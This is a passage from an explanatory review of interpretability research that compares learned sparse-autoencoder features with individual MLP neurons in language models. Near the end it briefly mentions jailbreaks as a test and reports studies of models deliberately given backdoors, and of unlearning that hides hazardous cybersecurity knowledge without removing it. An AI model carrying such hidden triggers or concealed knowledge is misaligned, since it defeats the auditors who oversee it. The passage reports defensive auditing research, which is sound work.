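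Learned features were clearly better at narrow properties. For 76% of the 1,500 two-word phrases mentioned earlier, the top example for the transcoder's chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also studied a prompt asking for the translation of the Russian word for "red". The model used three polysemantic neurons on this prompt, and the transcoder combined between two and four neurons into cleaner features for "red".

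Results from vision models also favour learned features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from a large user study so that their score would agree with what people see as one concept. Larger dictionaries contained more high-scoring units.

### Reconstruction error and what it costs

An autoencoder's output never equals the activations exactly, so anyone who explains a model through its features is explaining a slightly different model. Researchers measure the cost by feeding the reconstruction back in and checking how much worse the predictions get. The usual figure is

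share recovered = (loss without the layer − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the layer − normal loss)

The 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues learned preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the model's loss. For example, if the normal loss were 3 and removing the layer raised it to 4, replacing the layer's activations with their reconstruction from the features would give a loss of 3.21.

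Using more features and a weaker penalty raised the share to 94.5%, with 131,072 features. But this makes the code larger and less sparse, and the dictionary needs more parameters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that 100 features per neuron in a layer of 10,000 neurons would need about 20 billion parameters. They also warned that the percentages make the method look better than it is, because removing a layer altogether is a poor baseline. A transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP layer can reach similar figures.

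Another reply is to design better autoencoders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists variants that reduce the reconstruction error by enforcing sparsity in different ways, and others that change the training objective. But a smaller error doesn't always bring better features. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested whether features separate the meanings of ambiguous words. The designs with the best balance of error and sparsity were not always better at this, and larger dictionaries helped only up to a point.

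A larger error in the activations does not always mean more damage to the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and passed their output through one trained linear map. This reproduced the layer's output much less accurately than a transcoder did, yet the model's predictions stayed closer to the original. Some of what the transcoder had learned to reconstruct evidently made little difference to the predictions.

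### Features that split

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same layer, a feature often splits into several. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to list a layer's true features, because the list depends on the size of the dictionary.

Some of the splits follow real distinctions. One of the three base64 features fires mainly on letters and another on single digits. The single-digit feature lowers the probability that the next token begins with a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

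Other splits are less convincing. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The network could instead have one direction for "the" and another for physics, and add them, but the sparsity penalty may hide this. If the two directions are perpendicular and both have strength 1, using a separate feature for each adds 2 to the penalty, while using a single feature halfway between them adds only 1.41. An autoencoder with enough features will therefore tend to learn the combination, whether or not it is a unit in the network. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility, but thought the network probably does have some such combinations. Particular nouns tend to follow "the" in a physics text, and the network can predict them more sharply with a dedicated feature than by adding two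 general tendencies.

They also replied more broadly that splitting does little harm. If true features come in tight clusters, a small dictionary gives a summary and a large one gives the details, and nobody needs to know the correct number. This is reasonable for base64 but works less well in general, because some features of a small dictionary also merge in a larger one.

Larger dictionaries also add surprisingly few features that recur across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. As dictionary size grew from 32,000 to a million features, the number found in both transcoders of a pair rose only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative signs separately.

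### Features absorbed by narrower ones

Absorption is a related fault, in which a feature fails to fire on some cases of its property because a narrower feature fires on them instead. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for sport and (0, 1) for what is specific to baseball. Football reports give (1, 0), and baseball reports give (1, 1), since baseball is always a sport. A dictionary with these two directions needs both at strength 1 to rebuild a baseball report, a total of 2. If (0.71, 0.71) replaces the baseball direction, that feature alone can rebuild the report at strength 1.41. The encoder can keep the sport feature silent on baseball reports by computing its strength as ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the report's two coordinates.

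The reconstruction is still perfect and the code is sparser, so the loss goes down. But the sport feature now fires on every sport except baseball. A researcher who saw it fire on football, tennis and rowing would label it "sport", and a monitor that relied on it would miss every baseball text.

The Arabic feature that did not activate on the prefix for "the" has this kind of gap. Bricken and colleagues dealt with it by looking together at all the features active on a text. This works only if someone already suspects a gap, because the missing cases don't appear among the feature's examples.

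More training data doesn't seem to reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million activation vectors, and those trained on less data often had less absorption. Shabalin and Piotrowski saw neither splitting nor absorption in their transcoders by default, but some changes to the training could cause them, so the problem depends on how researchers train the dictionary.

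### Different runs, different features

Training an autoencoder again on the same model and data can produce many different features, which is evidence against treating them as the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. For an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B and dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% of the features appeared in both runs. The newer TopK design was less consistent between runs than the older design, which uses a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

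This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who trained two language models from different starting weights and a dictionary for each. They matched each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with neurons. This test is more lenient, because it measures only whether two features are active in similar places, and one feature may be the match for several others. But it is a fairer comparison with neurons, because both models were retrained. When two autoencoders are trained on the same model, its neurons are identical in both runs.

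Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing an unstable one made little difference. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same regions of activation space across runs. If a group of features fills a plane with no preferred pair of axes, different runs may find different pairs of directions that describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs to build more stable dictionaries without losing accuracy.

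This makes instability less of a concern for learning what information a layer holds, but it remains a problem for labeling a single unstable feature, because another run would have divided the plane differently.

Too little training also explains some of the instability. Ghosh and colleagues compared small runs on Gemma-2-2B with a run on 500 million activation vectors. With 5 million vectors, 2% of the features closely matched one in the large run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with 5 million vectors, so a dictionary can reconstruct well long before its features become stable. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that more data will eventually give the same features if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. Nobody knows whether real activations meet the first condition.

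In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders with 32,000 features, 78% of the features that recurred between runs were neuron features. In one training setup, most of the others had stayed fairly close to the random directions they started from. So for an MLP layer, much of what a transcoder finds reliably was already available in the neurons. This result applies less to the residual stream, which has no neurons to copy.

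### Labels for learned features

Researchers still have to label a learned feature, even if it is stable and has a single meaning. They do this as they would for a neuron, by reading examples that activate the feature, starting with the strongest. A learned feature is less likely than a neuron to respond to both citations and Korean text, but a label based on its strongest examples can still be too narrow or too broad.

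One of the features that Bricken and colleagues found seems to prepare the model for a mathematical noun. It fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical writing, but it also fires on words such as "special" when a noun phrase follows, so the natural label, "the word 'the' in mathematics", would be wrong. Another feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", which stand for other journals from the same publisher.

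At first the researchers could see no rule for when the third base64 feature fired. One of the tokens that activated it most strongly was "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces written in base64, so they decoded the other examples too. These contained ordinary text, while the top examples of the other two features did not. The label "base64" would have fitted all three features, and what set the third apart was visible only after decoding the strings.

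Weak activations are also a problem for learned features. In the blind ratings, a feature's stronger activations fit its interpretation better than its weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the weaker activations may include some polysemanticity, or that a learned direction may be slightly off from the correct one.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe the general difficulty in terms of sets. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, and the inputs that activate a unit as another set. Finding the best unit for a concept is a separate problem from finding the best concept for a unit, and the answers need not agree. If a dictionary has no feature for Japanese baseball, for example, its best detector of Japanese baseball may be a feature for baseball in general. Someone who found that feature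 by searching with Japanese match reports could easily label it too narrowly, even if it responds only to baseball.

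## Interpreting neurons by what they do in the network

Researchers usually label both neurons and learned features by reading the texts that activate them. For an MLP neuron, this leaves out its effect on the network. Whatever text activates it, the neuron adds a multiple of the same output vector to the residual stream. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that MLP neurons promote particular words in the model's output. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons with this idea and concluded that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

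### Reading an output vector

A language model has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of each of these vectors with the final residual stream. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. We can also take the dot product of each token's vector with a single neuron's output vector. Suppose a neuron has the output vector (1, −2), "John" has the vector (−1, 1) and "the" has (1, 0). The dot products are −3 for "John" and 1 for "the". Leaving aside the final rescaling, an activation of 1 therefore lowers the logit of "John" by 3 and raises that of "the" by 1, and an activation of −1 does the opposite.

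This comparison ignores the layers between the neuron and the output, which may change the effect. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is meant to account for them. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here measure how much a slight change in each number at an earlier layer changes the values at the end of the network. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions, giving one linear map per layer. Anthropic, whose researchers introduced the method, warned in an October 2026 update that some positions have very noisy slopes that corrupt the average, so a J-lens reading is only an estimate of what a vector does.

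A label based on what a neuron or feature does can differ a lot from one based on what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Either label alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

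The researchers tested the two kinds of label separately. In the input test, a language model read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the unit more, on average, than the other five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model being studied wrote text, did the same with two random units, and asked a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the label.

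For MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of labels based on top examples passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of labels based on output vectors. In the output test, labels based on effects did better than labels based on top examples for every model and type of unit. For learned features in Gemma-2's residual stream, for example, 56.5% of labels based on effects passed, compared with 49.2% of labels based on top examples. Guessing would give 33%. Labels that combined both sources generally did best. Oikarinen and colleagues also treat explaining what activates a neuron and explaining how it affects the output as separate problems, and their comparison of scoring methods covers only labels for what activates a neuron.

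### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026) show in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream on two prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). The two subjects have nothing else obvious in common, so someone who looked only at what triggers the neuron would probably call it polysemantic. Transluce's automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

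The neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, and u is negative whenever the gate is open. The neuron therefore adds its output vector with the sign reversed, and this reversed vector promotes "John". A researcher who read the output vector without checking the activation's sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses the word.

Every MLP neuron has only one output vector, but that vector could promote two unrelated things at once, so the neuron isn't necessarily simple. Some neurons in CLIP, for example, contribute both ships and cars to the output. Shone and Dunlap looked for such mixtures and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

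This is a stronger claim about effects than the one in Cammarata's audit, which found one main function for about 90% of neuron poles, but the two figures measure different things. A neuron could add one concept on one prompt and, with its sign reversed, a different concept on another, without ever adding both at once. The 1% figure also depends on which concepts the researchers counted as unrelated and on how well the J-lens reads an output vector. If a neuron mainly prepares information for later neurons, its effect may be hard to express as a list of words.

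Whether the "John" neuron counts as monosemantic depends on what we want to know. It has one clear role if we want to explain why the model wrote "John", but it would be a poor detector of requests for help with cracking passwords, because it would also flag conversations about the Bible.

### Outputs across layers, and facts across neurons

Shone and Dunlap address two other reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. One is that a network seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. If so, neurons in different layers might have similar output vectors but different effects, and a researcher would need a new dictionary for each layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

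The design of the transformer makes this plausible, since a vector added at layer 10 is still part of the residual stream at layer 20 unless something cancels it. Later layers can use the same weights to read information from either source only if the vectors mean similar things. But training doesn't have to produce this arrangement, and the claim is only about "most layers", so there may be exceptions.

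The other reason is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons that are each understandable. For example, some neurons might contribute "France", others "capital city" and others "Paris" to the fact "Paris is the capital of France". We could understand each neuron separately and still find the fact hard to remove. If each neuron instead contributed a meaningless fragment, we could understand the fact only by combining them.

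### Tracing a circuit through neurons

To study the neurons behind a particular answer, researchers must first find them among hundreds of thousands. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for a simple grammatical task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They measured the model's choice as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the form with the wrong number.

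Switching off every neuron in turn would take too long, so each neuron's importance, called its attribution, was estimated from slopes. The basic estimate is the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by the slope of the verb preference with respect to that activation. A single slope can mislead when the network is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron's activation v is 1 for "parent" and 3 for "parents", and the preference depends on it through ReLU(v − 2). The slope at v = 3 is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, but the preference changes by only 1.

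Integrated Gradients, the usual method in this kind of work, averages the slope along the path from one activation to the other. In the example, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. But in a deep network the method is noisy, and it needs a separate calculation at every step.

Arora and colleagues got better results with a method called RelP, which needs only one such calculation. It holds part of each nonlinear operation fixed while computing slopes. In SiLU(g) = g × sigmoid(g), for example, it treats sigmoid(g) as a constant. It also fixes how strongly attention heads attend to each token. Gated neurons need one more correction. Take the neuron from earlier with g = 2 and u = 1.5, whose activation is about 2.64. Multiplying each input by its slope gives

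through g: 2 × (0.88 × 1.5) = 2.64

through u: 1.5 × (0.88 × 2) = 2.64

This credits the inputs with 5.28, twice the neuron's activation, so RelP halves both amounts. The changes affect only the estimates of importance, and the final tests use the original model.

For these tests, Arora and colleagues kept the highest-ranked units and set the others to their average activations. With "preference" meaning the average logit difference, they computed

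faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with all units ablated) / (normal preference − preference with all units ablated)

Suppose the normal preference is 4, ablating all the units reduces it to 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. The reverse experiment ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the preference is then 0.2, the same formula gives 0.05. This second score is called completeness, and its best value is 0 because ablating a complete circuit leaves nothing that could do the task.

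Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the layers' outputs, which earlier work had used as its baseline. With Integrated Gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features from sparse autoencoders. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. On two Gemma-2 models, tested with Integrated Gradients, neurons also performed much better than layer outputs and comparably to learned features.

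The comparison was fair to learned features, since RelP could be applied to them too and their circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. So neurons had seemed to give large circuits largely because of the choice of baseline and attribution method. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, since two hundred neurons could control the verb without anyone being able to say what each contributes. The task also used only four sentence templates.

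#### From Dallas to Austin

A second task comes closer to testing whether the neurons are readable. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to get from the city to Texas, then to Austin. Using RelP, they identified 257 important neurons. They then chose 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had used cross-layer transcoders, whose learned features can write to several layers, to find the same groups in a different model.

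They tested the groups by multiplying their neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

They also scaled a single neuron from the "say a capital" group across 50 such questions, and in a majority of them the model's top answer changed from the capital to the state. In the earlier test of labels in GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. The neuron's automatic label is that it activates on the word "is" in text about state capitals. This accurately describes when the neuron fires but omits the effect shown by the experiment, that it pushes the model to name the capital.

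These 23 neurons are good examples of neurons with understandable effects, but they are less than a tenth of the 257 in the circuit, and researchers favoured neurons whose descriptions already made sense when selecting them. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Groups of neurons that recur

A circuit for one task doesn't show whether the model uses the same neurons together on other tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that the model uses together, without choosing the tasks first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and found the five most important neurons in each layer for predicting the next token. They connected neurons that appeared together much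 more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities".

The clearest example has six neurons in six layers. It makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". To test it, Shilov and colleagues took 8,000 prompts that ended in "an" and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence:

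| What they set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons except four that rank among the most important on over 20% of prompts | 3.15 |
| All MLP neurons except those four and the six community neurons | 0.053 |

The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons. For most of these prompts, keeping just ten of them left the prediction nearly unchanged. Removing only the six neurons damaged the prediction more than removing almost all of the neurons did, perhaps because the remaining neurons pushed it in the wrong direction.

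Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the others made up for the loss. A test that silenced only one would therefore not show what it does.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of other communities. The table gives the top prediction for four prompts before and after they removed a community, with its probability:

| What the community does | Neurons | Prompt | Before | After |
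|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" | "are" (1.00) | "is" (0.65) |
| Detects a plural "-s" | 9 | "Finally, some NGOs" | "are" (0.13) | "leaders" (0.53) |
| Multiplies | 42 | "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" | 47 (1.00) | 43 (0.51) |
| Makes "fraction" less likely | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" (0.21) | "fractions" (0.74) |

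The last community shows why a neuron's effects can reveal something that its triggers don't. The two neurons in this community suppress a word, so that word may be missing from the texts that activate them. Someone reading the top examples would have to notice that the word wasn't there.

The communities still cover only a small share of prompts. For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community was both necessary and sufficient when it had to account for the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers. The share fell to 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. The method could have missed some communities because it considered only the last token of each prompt and excluded groups of more than 128 neurons. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining predictions may not depend on small groups of neurons.

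### A whole model, neuron by neuron

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay, makes the most ambitious case for neurons. In it, Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

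To test how much of this activity the model needs, they kept only the most strongly activated neurons among the chosen experts on each token and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2 nats, for example, would rise to about 2.06, which is roughly like choosing among 7.8 equally likely tokens instead of 7.4. So the model loses little when most of its expert neurons are set to zero on any one token, though different neurons matter on different tokens.

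Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The stronger a neuron's activation, the more the network depends on it and the more precisely researchers can describe it. These findings help with the problem of weak activations, which had made labels based on top examples unreliable. If they hold generally, a label that ignores weak activations misses many of the neuron's responses but few of the ones that matter to the network. In vision models, however, Oikarinen and Weng found that the highest activations accounted for very little of a neuron's effect. The two results concern different kinds of network, and the tails that Tigges and colleagues use contain far more activations than a list of top examples.

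#### Counting a neuron's roles

Tigges and colleagues counted the different things a neuron does by examining its circuits. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and how later neurons used the result. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

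*NeuronScope* could count the same behaviour twice when its descriptions used different words. Grouping by circuits avoids this, because two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly.

Circuit-based modes are a good way to summarize what a neuron does, but counting them still requires a choice about what to compare. The "John" neuron presumably gets its input from different earlier neurons for the password cracker and the Gospel, but later parts of the network may use "John" in the same way. The neuron would then have two modes if we grouped cases by their causes and one if we grouped them by their effects. A count that uses both depends on the weight given to each.

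#### Predicting when a neuron fires

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each. A judge given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison was with random text.

The invented neuron whose top examples are all baseball reports might really fire only on scoring plays. If we labeled it "baseball" and tested the label on 100 passages where it fires and 100 random ones, the judge would get nearly everything right with the wrong label, because all the passages where it fires are about baseball and hardly any of the random ones are. If we replaced the random passages with baseball articles about contracts and injuries, the judge would predict "fires" every time and score 50%.

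Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to how often a judge is right when it predicts a rare event. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of its flags would be correct.

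In the simulation test, which is harder, a model used the description to predict a neuron's activation at each token, and Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with the predicted ones. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.08 of that, the predicted activations would undo about 0.058.

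The 73% figure reflects two things that the 95% figure doesn't. The simulator has to get the strength and position of each activation right, not only whether the neuron fires somewhere in the passage, and errors are weighted by how much they harm the model's predictions. This is similar in aim to the ablation scoring that Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 but mostly lacked the resources to use. However, the result applies only where activations are high. It doesn't show how often a simulator would wrongly predict a strong activation on text where the neuron is quiet, which is the error an overly broad label produces.

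The agents could also use their descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that a description captures something that activates the neuron, rather than just fitting the examples in the collection. But the test doesn't rule out a label that is too broad. Text about a home run could activate the baseball neuron more strongly than anything in the collection, whether we had labelled the neuron "baseball" or "scoring plays".

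### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from one model. inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token still rose about twentyfold. The other families showed the same trend, though less steeply:

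| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share supports the view that neurons become more selective as models grow. The rising number matters more to someone trying to explain everything a model does on a given token, because 286,000 labels are too many for a person to read. Part of the rise could come from how the study sets its limit, which is 2.9% of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their limit is smaller. A loss of 3 nats gives a limit of 0.087 nats, and a loss of 2 nats gives 0.058.

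These numbers are compatible with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because the two results come from different tests. The 200 neurons preserve the model's choice between two forms of a verb while the other neurons are held at their average activations. The 286,000 have to preserve the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary while the others are set to zero. A model can therefore need very many neurons to write ordinary text but only a few to make a particular decision. The smaller number is the relevant one for explaining why a model gave a certain answer, provided that a comparable circuit exists for answers more complicated than "is" or "are".

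inneratom-ai also points out that the 7.8% of neurons kept in Goodfire's test leaves out the shared expert, which stayed fully active. Counting it raises the share to about 18%. If all the active neurons compete in one ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. That is a correction rather than a refutation, since most of the neurons are still unnecessary on any one token.

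### Selective neurons or a selective router

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective partly because of the router. If a router sent only punctuation to one expert, every neuron in that expert would have only punctuation in its top examples, even if the neuron's own weights didn't distinguish punctuation from other tokens.

inneratom-ai found signs of this. The strongest activations of expert neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only when the study measured them on the tokens that the router had sent to them. In two models, it then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so in these models much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

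The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the check on this model, and notes that its choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Researchers also disagree about how routers choose experts in general. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) contrasts the idea that experts specialize in domains with studies that link routing to the token's identity and the geometry of the activations.

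Even if a label fits a neuron largely because the router selects which tokens reach it, the label can still be correct for the neuron in use, because the neuron never runs on tokens sent elsewhere. The objection is stronger against extending Goodfire's results to dense models, where every neuron runs on every token. It doesn't apply to some of the other evidence, because the Llama models that Arora, Shilov, Shone and their colleagues studied have no router.

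### Familiar texts and unusual ones

The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blog post by testingthewaters, argues that researchers want to understand models mainly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. An explanation that works on ordinary text may not help with that. The post proposes that an explanation should let us predict what the model will do better than we could by reading the prompt.

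testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and lists several kinds that would make a harder test. They include random nonsense, strange tokens that make models misbehave, system prompts, and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Another suggestion is to invent a random process with hidden states, show the model a series of observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model couldn't have learned the pattern in training, so neurons that store familiar phrases would be of little use.

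The post gives no evidence that neurons are harder to interpret on such texts. But the concern is reasonable, because labels for units in BERT changed completely between collections of text, and a neuron that is inactive on ordinary prose could matter a great deal during a jailbreak. The agents' record-breaking texts only partly address this concern, since they test a description on new inputs of the kind it already covers. Goodfire doesn't seem to have replied publicly to this post or to inneratom-ai, although a response was requested in both cases.

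In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) come closest to a test on harder material. They treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", a fixed vector that the model adds only in certain contexts. They chose neurons by both their triggers and their effects, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. They steered the model about as well as vectors from trained methods.

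Shone and Dunlap also compared models' neurons before and after extra training that deliberately gave the models hidden flaws, such as a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger). The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. In another experiment, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.
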